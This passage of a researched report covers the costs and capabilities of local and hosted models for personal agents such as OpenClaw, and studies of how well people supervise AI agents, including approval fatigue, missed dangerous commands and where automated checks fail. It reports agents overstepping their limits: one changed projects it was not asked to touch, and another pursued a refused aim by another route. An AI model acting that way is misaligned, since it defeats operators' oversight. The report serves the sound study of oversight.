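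These budgets are sensitive to the length of the context. In March 2026, a developer of OpenClaw added an option to start each check-in with a fresh session, and estimated that this would reduce the context from about 100,000 tokens to between 2,000 and 5,000. At the Opus 5.5 price, without caching, the daily cost would fall from $19.20 to less than a dollar. By default, OpenClaw still runs check-ins in the agent's main conversation, so they become more expensive as that conversation grows. The operator can reduce the cost by choosing fresh sessions, a cheaper model or limited hours. Running check-ins only from eight in the morning until midnight would save a third.

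Documents can also add a lot to the cost. Anthropic estimates that an average web page takes 2,500 tokens and a research paper PDF takes 125,000. Reading that paper once with Opus 5.5 costs 50 cents. With Haiku 5.5, prompts over 100,000 tokens cost five times as much per token, so the higher rate applies to a prompt containing even one such paper.

Early users spent more than these sums suggest. Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson* reports spending over $400 on Claude in one week while using OpenClaw, around the time Steinberger joined OpenAI. The post attributes this to the large context at the start of each session and to the extra agents that the system launched in parallel. It also mentions people who lost $20 overnight through a badly configured heartbeat. Anthropic did not allow its flat-rate subscriptions to be used with OpenClaw, so every mistake added to the bill. By comparison,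 the post suggests that a $10 monthly subscription to the Chinese provider MiniMax would get an operator "very far".

*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score falls each year to between a fifth and a tenth of its previous level. The newest models don't necessarily get cheaper, though. An autumn 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Opus 4.6, from February of that year, at $5 per million input tokens, and Opus 5.5 is a fifth cheaper per token. But Anthropic's newer models divide the same text into about 30% more tokens, so a page costs about 4% more to read with Opus 5.5, unless it comes from the cache. An operator who is satisfied with last year's level of ability therefore saves far more than one who always wants the best model.

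This makes it hard to justify a local model on cost alone. At $79 a month, Opus 5.5 would take more than two and a half years to cost as much as a $2,500 RTX 5090, before counting electricity and the rest of the computer. A model that fits on the card is also weaker than Opus 5.5, so a cheap hosted model is a fairer comparison. At Haiku's $2 a month, the card would never pay for itself. Local models make more sense for people who use them very heavily, already own a suitable computer, or have private data they don't want to send to a company.

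### How far local models trail

Open models, whose weights anyone can download, lagged the best closed models by an average of four months between January and late May 2026, according to Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (2026). They compared models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day in that period, they took the best open model so far and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better.

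That test is lenient because it counts an open model as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of random resamplings of the data. If the open model's score has to be strictly higher, the lag grows to six months. The average gap in score was 8 points, which is about seven months of progress, since Epoch AI finds that the best score has been rising by about 14 points a year. Using a different index, yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, found that the open GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model available was still nine points ahead of it. The lag can be short even when the difference in ability is large, if the newest closed models have just improved sharply.

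Hardly anyone can run leading open models such as GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 at home. Hardware Corner's *OpenClaw (local)* lists GLM-5 at 744 billion parameters and Kimi K2.5 at a trillion. At 4 bits per parameter, their weights take up 372 GB and 500 GB, so they need a server with several graphics cards or a Mac with 512 GB of memory.

In August 2025, Somala and Emberson estimated that models that fit on a single gaming graphics card lag 6 to 12 months behind frontier models. The lag was 6.3 months on a general index, a little over seven months on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, and 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers.

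This lag is longer mainly because of the limit on model size, but the two studies also used different benchmarks, periods and methods. The study of gaming cards draws a trend line through each group's best models and measures the distance between the lines, without the 5% allowance. It also includes only models that fit entirely on the card. Operators can run somewhat larger models by moving part of the weights to ordinary memory, but the models then run much more slowly.

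A newer model suggests the gap hasn't closed. Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, released in February 2026, scores 144.9 in Epoch's table. It has 35 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active. The best closed model had reached about the same score in March 2025, so the lag was roughly 11 months. The uncertainty is large, with a range of 141 to 151 for the Qwen score. Epoch tested the version that Alibaba hosts, and a 4-bit copy may do slightly worse.

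Both lags probably understate the difference for agents. Epoch notes that small open models are more likely to be optimised for particular benchmarks, and that open models tend to do worse on private tests. Even the best open model trailed by six to seven months on cyber tasks in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Three of the four measures in the gaming-card study test single answers, not long series of tool calls, where an early error can spoil the rest. Epoch's newer index includes more varied tasks, but Interconnects, a newsletter that follows open models, calls it an incomplete picture because it uses simple standard set-ups instead of the harnesses that developers train their models to use.

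Evidence on small models in actual agents is mostly anecdotal. Paterson's two weeks without a failure is encouraging, but comes from one person's set-up and tasks. Hardware Corner considers models above 190 billion parameters much better at avoiding tool errors and keeping track of long jobs. Other operators warn that some mixture-of-experts models with good scores get stuck repeating the same tool calls, and that models around 14 billion parameters are marginal.

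The best hosted models aren't reliable workers either. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports a November 2026 test in which six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, attempted tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. An operator with a local model will probably have to correct more mistakes, and has to wait longer for each attempt.

### Could one card run human-level AI?

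The lag applies only to existing models. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, concluded in 2023 that a single gaming card might have enough computing power for a human-level AI.

Byrnes based his estimate on the brain, which has about 10^14 synapses, the connections between nerve cells. An average synapse passes on a signal between once a second and once every ten seconds, which gives 10^13 to 10^14 signals a second. If a computer needs one operation for each signal, 10^14 operations a second would suffice, and Byrnes regards this as a very conservative upper limit. The RTX 4090 performs about 8.3 × 10^13 operations a second.

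One critic replied that a card reaches such speeds only when it multiplies large, densely filled tables of numbers. The brain's connections are sparse, so a dense table would be mostly zeros, and the card would need around 10^17 operations a second to do the same work. Memory speed would also limit the card, as in the speed formula above. If each signal requires reading about one byte, the card has to read 10^14 bytes a second. An RTX 4090 reads about 10^12, so by this estimate one would need a hundred cards. A computer engineer who works on AI chips added that 68 trillion connections at one byte each would fill 68 terabytes, nearly 3,000 times the card's memory.

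Byrnes answered that these calculations assume copying the brain synapse by synapse, while a programmer only has to reproduce what the brain computes. Groups of a hundred or more nerve cells may work as one unit, which a chip could reproduce in a few simple steps. He thinks the number of synapses overstates the brain's useful capacity by a factor of 100 to 1,000. He also guessed that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, did roughly as much work as the brain's language areas with a tenth of the operations.

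The disagreement is about whether the brain's huge number of connections is essential to intelligence or a result of being built from nerve cells. Nobody knows, and the comparison with GPT-3 doesn't settle it. The critic who gave the hundred-card figure agreed that language models and the brain's language areas compute mostly the same thing, but another commenter wasn't convinced that language models came near human ability. The critics are right that operations per second alone are a poor measure, as the Mac Studio's speed shows. But the hundred-card figure is no more certain than Byrnes's estimate of one card, since it depends on an equally untested assumption about how the program would work. His estimate is best read as a reason not to rule out human-level AI on a home computer, and it doesn't indicate when somebody might write the program.

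Byrnes mainly estimated the computing needed to run a finished system, which does not show how much is needed to train one. Training can take an enormous amount of computing even if each answer afterwards takes little. Epoch estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 operations. An RTX 4090 performing 8.3 × 10^13 operations a second, with unlimited memory and no interruptions, would need about 2,200 years to do the same. One person might therefore someday run a human-level system on a machine far too slow to have trained it, but would still depend on whoever trained it and released the weights.

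### When the provider is out of the picture

Once someone has downloaded a model's weights, the developer can't see how that person uses the model. A provider that hosts a model can search the prompts it receives for signs of misuse, including patterns across many accounts. When the model runs locally, the only record is on the operator's own machine, and the operator can delete it.

Providers can also limit who uses a model. Anthropic offers its Mythos models only to organisations it has verified. It can also add filters to a model after release or slow down an account. OpenClaw warns that local models come without hosted providers' safety filters, and its earlier guide adds that small or heavily quantised models are more vulnerable to prompt injection. Moving an agent from a hosted to a local model may therefore remove some protection against strangers as well as the provider's control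 over the operator. The harness still applies any permissions the operator has set.

A provider can withdraw a hosted model. Anthropic has retired Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 from its own service, although they remain available through some partners. This is usually a nuisance for an operator, because an agent that worked well may behave differently with the replacement. But it also means that a provider that discovers a dangerous flaw can replace the model for everyone at once. With downloaded weights, the developer can only publish a better version. Each operator decides whether to install it, and the old copy works for as long as somebody keeps it.

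As a middle option, companies such as Fireworks and Together run open models for paying customers, so a person with a Raspberry Pi can use a model too large for a gaming card. The hosting company can monitor prompts and close accounts, but it has less control than Anthropic has over Claude, because a customer it turns away can take the same weights to another company or run them on a rented server.

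## Experiments on people who supervise agents

Even a provider that monitors an agent's prompts can't know which e-mails the operator wanted to keep, so the operator has to do most of the supervision. Researchers have begun to measure how well people supervise agents. They plant errors or unwanted actions in an agent's work and count how many the supervisor catches.

Long before AI agents existed, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave reasons to expect that people would supervise machines poorly. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), she noted that designers automate a job because a machine does it better than a person, and then ask a person to check that the machine is doing it properly. When little happens, even a motivated observer can't keep watching effectively for much more than half an hour. Operators who no longer do the work also lose the practice they need to take over when the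 machine fails. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) trace today's concern about supervising AI agents to her argument.

### One dangerous command among many prompts

Permission prompts seem to avoid Bainbridge's problem, because the operator only has to answer when asked. Claude Code users approve 97% of these prompts, but most of the requests are harmless, so the approval rate doesn't show whether users read them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that used a planted danger to test whether they do.

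A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic also tested auto mode on the same commands. In this mode, an automated check reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment.

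The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%) and auto mode stopped 937 (89%). Anthropic reports that auto mode alone stopped 800 and the testers alone stopped 6. The other numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If either the testers or the automated check could veto a command, together they would have stopped 943 of 1,053, or 89.6%. That is about half a percentage point more than the check alone and 76 points more than the testers alone.

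The testers caught even fewer of the commands that auto mode missed than their own low catch rate would suggest. If their refusals had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have caught about 16 of those 116 commands, but they caught only 6. Perhaps those commands looked less alarming to both people and software. A second reviewer helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first, and the testers and auto mode often made the same ones.

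It also matters whether auto mode or a person makes the final decision. If auto mode had referred its 937 suspicious commands to the testers, and they had answered as they did in the experiment, they would have stopped only 137. A warning would presumably have made them read more carefully, though the experiment can't show by how much.

The experiment also does not show how much an attentive person could add to auto mode. No group of testers was told to look for dangerous commands, and none worked on their own projects. An expert who read every command might catch many of the 116 that auto mode allowed. Anthropic also does not report how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked in the experiment. Without that false-alarm rate, the 89% is hard to judge, because software that blocked everything would score 100%.

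Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result because it sells Claude Code, and it published the figures in the announcement that auto mode would become the default on several plans a week later. The testers had nothing of their own to lose, which may have made them careless, although people who know they are being evaluated usually take more care. Chance could shift the 13.6% by only about two points either way. A larger doubt is whether a paid session resembles ordinary work. Even so, the testers would have had to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands to match auto mode, so auto mode would probably still rank ahead after a large correction. Willison pointed out that it still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. No outside group appears to have repeated the experiment.

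### How much of this is fatigue

Early in a session, testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts they stopped about 5%, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. This is the most direct experimental evidence so far of approval fatigue in people who supervise agents.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, a study of how software practitioners handle permission requests, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) draw a link to older research on security warnings, which people notice less the more often they see them. About a third of the 107 practitioners who answered the survey questions on permissions said they had become less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues suspect the true share is higher, since the answers were self-reported.

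The 17% and 5% rates come from different people, because each tester saw only one dangerous prompt. This weakens the comparison, since those who had already answered 50 prompts may have clicked through prompts quickly from the start. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers were in the late group, or whether the vendor chose the moment of the swap at random.

Fatigue also explains only a small part of the failures. If all the testers had done as well as those early in a session, they would have stopped about 179 commands instead of 143, and 874 would still have gone through. Most testers approved a dangerous command even early in a session. Reducing the number of prompts may be worthwhile, but this experiment gives little reason to think it would make people reliable.

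### When the request is easy to read

A tester who approves a dangerous command may not have read it, or may have read it without seeing the danger. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) used requests that were much easier to understand. Its 113 participants, all in the United States and none working in the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through one day of e-mail, calendar tasks and a trip to the airport.

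The assistant attempted 18 actions, 11 of which the day's tasks required. The other seven went beyond what the user had asked for. For example, it tried to buy a $25 lounge pass, read private messages and permanently delete an old timesheet. Each prompt described the action in plain language, including the amount, recipient or data involved.

Yan compared three ways of giving permission:

- The first group approved or refused every action.
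- In the second group, a model reviewed the actions first. It let eight run and passed ten to the participant, including all seven that nobody had requested.
- The third group set standing rules in advance. For spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information, each participant chose "allow", "ask" or "never". Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

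| | Every action | Model reviews first | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Unrequested actions stopped | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Unrequested actions approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on permissions | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The first group stopped unrequested actions at more than four times the rate of Anthropic's testers, while refusing only about 6% of the required actions. This is some evidence that an attentive person can supervise better than the 13.6% figure suggests. Yan's participants had few prompts to answer, could understand them, and had reason to refuse more than a third of the actions. Anthropic's testers faced a single dangerous command in a whole session. The studies differ in too many other ways to show which of these features explains the higher rate.

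Not every approval in Yan's study was a mistake. Thirty of the 34 people in the first group let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, which many users would welcome. Excluding that action lowers the group's approval rate from 40% to 32%.

In the second group, a model checked the actions but the participants decided whether to allow them, and nearly half of the unrequested actions went ahead. The model had flagged all seven. It could have stopped every one if Yan had given it the power to block, but it would also have stopped three of the 11 required actions.

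Standing rules, which a person sets in advance, gave the weakest protection of the three designs, mainly because participants postponed the decision. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 by hand. Participants received 56 prompts for actions they had said before the task that the assistant should never take, and they approved 24 of them.

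It is unclear why people with rules approved more often when asked. Some of the difference comes from selection, because anyone who chose "never" for a category saw no prompts for it, which left the more permissive people to answer. But even if every automatic block counts as a refusal, 60% of the unrequested actions went ahead among people with rules, compared with 40% in the first group. Perhaps setting rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. All three groups reported high levels of control.

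Approval fatigue can't easily explain this result either, because the group with the most prompts was the most likely to refuse. A session of about 11 minutes may be too short for fatigue to develop.

The study was a simulation without real money or accounts, and its four categories were broad. Yan also added people to the rules group after the initial random assignment. In the original sample, which had only 16 people in the rules group, the difference between that group and the first group was slightly larger. The difference between the rules group and the second group was no longer statistically reliable after a correction for multiple comparisons.

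### Feeling, looking and being vigilant

Many operators let an agent finish and then inspect the result. Dissanayake and colleagues tested this with 36 programmers, who each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's first attempt was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a silent defect, so the code was wrong but passed the supplied tests. In the remaining two the defect was visible, because the tests failed and a comment pointed out the problem. The instructions warned that passing the tests did not guarantee correct code.

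In one task, the program had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds. The silent defect made it ignore refunds. Rerunning the supplied example could not reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero.

The programmers resolved 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five. Their average confidence was nearly the same whether or not they had fixed the defect.

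Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight that people often conflate. "Perceived oversight" is how vigilant the programmers felt, which the researchers measured by asking how confident and thorough they thought they had been. "Behavioural oversight" is visible checking, such as reading the code or running extra tests. "Effective oversight" is vigilance that achieves its purpose, which in this experiment meant finding and fixing the defect.

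In 65 of the 71 cases, the programmer did something beyond the compulsory tests, but in only 40 did the extra check concern a risk specific to the task. In 35 cases, it produced evidence that could reveal the defect. The programmer recognised the defect in 30 of these and misread the evidence in the other five. Programmers fixed 26 of the 30 defects they recognised this way, and fixed two more defects by other routes.

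A record of activity is therefore weak evidence of supervision. Programmers who found the defect spent longer on the task (10.8 minutes on average, compared with 5.8) and spent a larger share of that time not typing, possibly because they were reading and thinking. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably show whether a programmer had found the defect. Self-assessment was slightly more useful when the researchers compared each person's own ratings, because people were more likely to have found the defect when they felt they had been more thorough than usual. It is less useful for comparing one person with another, which is a reason for caution about the finding that 48% of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they read permission requests carefully.

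Participants with more programming skill resolved more of the silent defects: 17% for self-described beginners, 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced ones, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents had no measurable effect. The difference in skill is a problem for solo-built systems, since people who rely on an agent because they can't program are the least able to check the programs it writes.

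An obvious failure may briefly restore attention. The programmers resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came straight after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 (9.1%) when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. Seeing a visible failure had no overall benefit, since the programmers resolved 39% of the silent defects that came before one and 40% of those that came after.

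If the effect is real, it supports Bainbridge's argument, because operators rarely have reason to become suspicious of a reliable agent. For example, if an agent has sorted the inbox correctly for a month, its operator has had no reminder to check its work.

Feedback may help for longer. After three tasks, the programmers saw how their solutions had done, and their success with silent defects rose from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second. Their checks were better targeted but no more frequent. Practice may explain part of the improvement.

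The overall rate of 39% depends heavily on the defects that the researchers chose. Programmers resolved 75% of the silent defects in the billing task but only 8% of those in a task about overlapping class times. One participant also said they had put in less effort than they would for serious work because the tasks felt unimportant.

### When to ask for confirmation

If people can check only some of an agent's work, the timing of those checks matters. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, first watched eight people use commercial agents. Most looked at the final result, went back through the steps to find the first error, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid everything from that point.

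One wrong step can spoil all the later ones. If each step succeeds with probability p, a task of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. Zhou and colleagues used an eight-step shopping task with a success rate of 87.5% per step, so the agent would complete the task correctly about 34% of the time (0.875⁸).

They then calculated how long a person should expect to spend if the next check comes after a given number of steps:

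expected time = confirmation + P(no error) × remaining time + Σ P(first error at step m) × (diagnosis + correction + redoing + remaining time)

The sum covers every step at which the first error could occur. Checking more often adds confirmation time but reduces how much work the agent builds on an error. An algorithm works backwards from the end of the task to find the checkpoints with the lowest expected time.

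Zhou and colleagues compared these checkpoints with a single check at the end. Each of 48 participants tried both with a simulated agent in online shopping, image editing and a cooking game. The checkpoints reduced the average time per task from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5%, and 39 of the 48 people (81%) preferred them. They reduced the time by about 29% when the error came early in the task and by 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late.

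Each confirmation also took 38% less time, because people had to consider only the most recent steps. This helps an operator who would otherwise have to review a long log at the end of a job.

The experiment measured time and preference, though, and didn't test whether people stop dangerous actions. Six of each participant's seven trials contained an error, so people had good reason to stay alert. The calculation also assumes that the agent can redo a wrong step, which is possible when it fills a shopping basket but not when it sends an e-mail that someone has read. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future systems could require a check before any high-stakes action, however reliable the agent is.

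Another assumption is that once a person has confirmed a step, everything up to that point is correct. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* left 43 of 71 silent defects unresolved, and at a checkpoint partway through, they could have confirmed work that contained such errors. In Zhou and colleagues' own preliminary study, people failed to identify an error in 5 of 40 trials.

### Noticing, understanding and stopping

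Anthropic's experiment mainly tests whether people notice danger, the first requirement of supervision, because the dangerous command was on the screen and the tester could refuse it before anything ran. The experiment can't distinguish testers who didn't read the command from those who didn't understand it.

*Looks Fine to Me* tests both noticing and understanding, and partly separates them, since some programmers never looked for the relevant problem while others produced the evidence and misread it. Yan's study used plain descriptions that made understanding easier, so it mostly tests whether people use their power to stop an action. Zhou and colleagues measure how much work an operator loses by finding an error late, in a setting where the agent can always redo the work.

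None of the four experiments tests whether a person can stop an agent that is already doing damage, or repair the damage afterwards. The software always waited for an answer or presented its work for inspection. An OpenClaw agent on its default settings doesn't wait, and the experiments don't measure how often its operator would notice a problem unprompted and stop the agent in time.

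## How people supervise agents in everyday use

Records of ordinary use avoid the artificial conditions of these experiments, but they show only what users clicked. Nobody knows how many of the approved actions should have been refused. The largest published records come from Anthropic and cover Claude Code, so they mostly describe programmers.

### Prompts, plans and standing rules

Claude Code users refuse 3% of its requests to carry out a single action but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. They therefore don't approve most actions simply because they accept whatever the agent proposes. Anthropic concludes that many users approve prompts by reflex.

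The evidence that people miss dangerous requests comes from the experiment with 1,053 testers. The two rates alone don't prove it, because most prompts concern harmless steps, whereas rejecting a plan is a normal way to ask for changes, and a user may do so just because they prefer another design.

Still, a plan is easier to judge than a permission prompt. The user reads it once, before the work starts, and checks it against what they want, which they know better than anyone. Permission prompts interrupt the work, and the user has to decide whether to approve commands they may not understand. A user with little time probably gets more from reading one plan than from answering fifty prompts, as long as the agent then follows the plan.

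Many users choose to see fewer permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode, and 62% of users have at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that lets certain commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

Hardly anyone with these rules has a restrictive one. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allow any command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python. A Python program can delete or upload files as easily as a direct command can, so the second kind of rule gives the agent almost as much freedom as the first. The conclusion about restrictive rules assumes that both figures are shares of all active users, as the wording suggests.

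The 97% therefore covers only the prompts that still appear, and excludes people who find prompts annoying enough to switch them off. Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier approval rate of 93%, but the difference could reflect changes in who uses Claude Code and which actions still trigger a prompt.

All these figures predate August 2026, when auto mode became the default for new sessions on several plans. In October, Anthropic announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. Auto mode returns to manual approval only after it blocks three actions in a row or twenty in one session. Someone who starts with this default will see few approval prompts and will supervise mainly by noticing what the automated check let through.

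### What changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that experienced Claude Code users use full auto-approval more often than new users, but also interrupt Claude more often. Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions run with full auto-approval, so that no action waits for a person. By 750 sessions, the share exceeds 40%. Users with about 10 sessions stop Claude in 5% of turns, and experienced users do so in about 9%. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it.

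Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% lasted at least about 25 minutes in autumn 2025 and more than 45 minutes in early January 2026, before becoming somewhat shorter. The increase was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic thinks better models explain only part of it.

Some people now delegate more work to agents than anyone could follow action by action. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own staff use its programming agent, Codex, much more intensively than outsiders do. It found that the median employee had Codex working for 2.5 hours on 11 June 2026. Employees at the 99th percentile averaged about 71 hours of agent work a day, the equivalent of three agents running around the clock.

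Anthropic thinks auto-approval rises because users change how they supervise. Newcomers approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The rise could also be neglect. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted.

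The rise in interruptions supports Anthropic's view, since people who had stopped paying attention would presumably interrupt less. But Anthropic notes that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input. And once approval prompts are off, users can stop an agent only by interrupting it, so some of the increase may replace refusals they would once have made at a prompt.

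Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32%, users supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, they found Claude slow, stuck or excessive. In 19%, they had received enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed the requirements. Stopping a dangerous action is not among the common reasons that Anthropic lists, although its list is incomplete. Interruptions are good evidence that users were present and steering the work, but weaker evidence that they were guarding against harm.

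The most experienced users are also unusually heavy users. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. These users may have supervised differently from the start, so the figures may partly reflect differences between heavy and light users. Anthropic also reports the two trends separately, so the people who approve everything may not be the people who interrupt. A better test would measure how often users interrupt auto-approved sessions and how much harm that prevents.

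People may intervene less because an agent has improved, not because they are neglecting supervision. Anthropic's staff went from 5.4 interventions per session in August 2025 to 3.3 in December, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. On complex tasks, Claude also stops to ask for clarification more often than users interrupt it, and 11% of all its stops are requests for approval before an action. Anthropic warns that these questions may be unnecessary or come at the wrong moments.

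### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic has also compared how much harm occurs in real sessions with and without auto mode. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm, and from 0 to 10 on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 corresponds to deleting rows from a database that a live service depends on.

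Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of at least that severity which the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These rates cover only sessions that the safety systems had flagged as suspicious, so they don't apply to ordinary sessions. The flagging alone could also produce the gap between the two modes. Suppose each mode had 63 seriously harmful sessions, but the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,600 auto mode sessions, perhaps because blocked attempts can also trigger a flag. The rates would then be 6.3% and 2.4%. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions of each kind it examined.

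Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may differ in skill and in the work they do. Some people may approve actions manually because they work on live systems, where a mistake is more serious. In addition, both the grading and auto mode rely on a model, so the grader could overlook the same kinds of harm that auto mode lets through.

The direction of the result agrees with the experiment on planted commands, which makes it more believable. But the size of the gap is uncertain, and the comparison leaves out bypass mode.

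### What practitioners say they do

Salerno and colleagues asked people why they check some actions and not others. They interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About a third of the 107 said they skim permission requests, and 21% said they approve them by default.

Asked about oversight in general, 69% of respondents said they interrupt or redirect the agent while it works, 52% check the result afterwards, about half set limits beforehand, and 40% let it run with little monitoring. Respondents could choose several answers. Many people evidently adjust their supervision to the task: 70% pay more attention when the work is important or risky, while 32% relax once the agent has performed reliably. One interviewee with three hours until a deadline described reading nothing and only checking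 that the program worked before releasing it.

The main reasons for granting or refusing a request were as follows:

| Response | Kind of request or situation | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| More likely to grant | Read-only access | 98% |
| | Work in a controlled or isolated environment | 82% |
| | Clearly limited access | 81% |
| | A tool or vendor they trust | 57% |
| | Safeguards against risky actions | 55% |
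| Less likely to grant | Deleting files | 69% |
| | A request that doesn't fit the task | 67% |
| Would never grant | Access to sensitive data | 62% |
| | Access to e-mail or other personal information | 59% |
| | Full administrator rights | 56% |
| | Deletion | 23% |

An agent can satisfy these sensible criteria and still do something unwanted. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and it changed others as well. Another refused several of an agent's requests, and the agent then stopped asking and continued by a different route. The interviewee could not tell whether this route respected the earlier refusals. Refusing a request blocks a single action, and the agent may still pursue the same aim in another way.

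The survey measures people's beliefs about themselves. For example, 73% said they fully understood how their agents behave, but 63% doubted whether the agents did what they claimed. Salerno and colleagues recruited through professional contacts and online communities, which may have attracted people with strong views on permissions.

Live supervision appears much rarer in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, for which Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them colleagues at Microsoft, in July and August 2025. The developers set limits, planned with the agent and reviewed its results, but most never looked at its reasoning while it worked, and the few who did mostly skimmed it.

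This is some evidence against the idea that experienced users watch for trouble, but it is not decisive. The developers gave their agents small tasks that finished quickly, so there was little to watch, and the interviews took place a year before the survey. People can also interrupt an agent without watching it steadily. Some of the developers, for example, became suspicious only when a run took unusually long.

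Reviewing the agent's output was the most common topic in these interviews, and the developers had found four ways to shorten the review. They treated the agent's plan as an account of what it had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was right, skimmed the output for anything odd, and trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. One developer had released a feature written in Go, a programming language that was new to them a month earlier.

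Dhanorkar and colleagues call these shortcuts necessary adaptations, since nobody can read everything an agent produces. But each can miss a particular kind of error. Tests passed despite the silent defects reported in *Looks Fine to Me*, and carefully correcting a plan doesn't help if the agent departs from it and the developer never checks the work against it. Some developers vary their effort for this reason. One read and approved every line of serious software, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes.

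### From a programmer's desk to a phone

The Claude Code figures come from interactive sessions, and Anthropic reports that the tool's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. A person whose OpenClaw agent works overnight and sends messages to their phone is in a very different position. Many people want a personal agent so that they don't have to be present while it works.

Automated tasks may also end before anyone can intervene. In a large agent service described in *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (2026), 36% of tasks started automatically. These tasks were active for a median of 7.6 seconds, compared with 21.1 seconds for tasks that a user started. The service's agents were not necessarily personal ones, but an operator who learns of an eight-second task from a phone notification will almost always be too late to interrupt it.

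An agent's work on software is also unusually easy to supervise, as Anthropic acknowledges. Programmers can test the result, compare versions and review a change before releasing it. People have few such checks on an agent that handles their email.

Anthropic's data on its public API, the service through which other developers connect their agents to Claude, cover more kinds of work. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls, Claude judged that 0.8% were irreversible and that 73% had a human involved in some way. It tended to overestimate human involvement, so 73% is an upper limit. Involvement fell from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex. At a rate of 0.8%, an agent that makes 200 tool calls a day would take one or two irreversible actions daily. The rate is probably higher for an agent that mainly writes to people, since almost half of the calls in the sample were for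 software development.

The survey gives two further reasons for caution. Most respondents would never give an agent access to e-mail or other personal information, but an operator who wants help with an inbox must grant that access. People who run personal agents may therefore be more tolerant of risk than the professionals in these studies. Also, 31% of respondents said they were more careful at work than on personal projects, so the same person may supervise less closely at home.

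The general pattern probably carries over. People pay attention to the actions they consider risky and relax as requests become familiar. The percentages are unlikely to transfer and may well be too favourable.

### Evidence on personal agents

No comparable record has surfaced of how people running OpenClaw or any other personal agent answer its prompts or interrupt it. OpenClaw's design is part of the reason. It runs on the operator's machine, which also stores the transcripts, and its default settings for that machine produce no permission prompts to count. A model provider receives the model calls but can't easily reconstruct the rest of what the agent did. Anthropic says it can't reliably link separate API requests into one agent's session.

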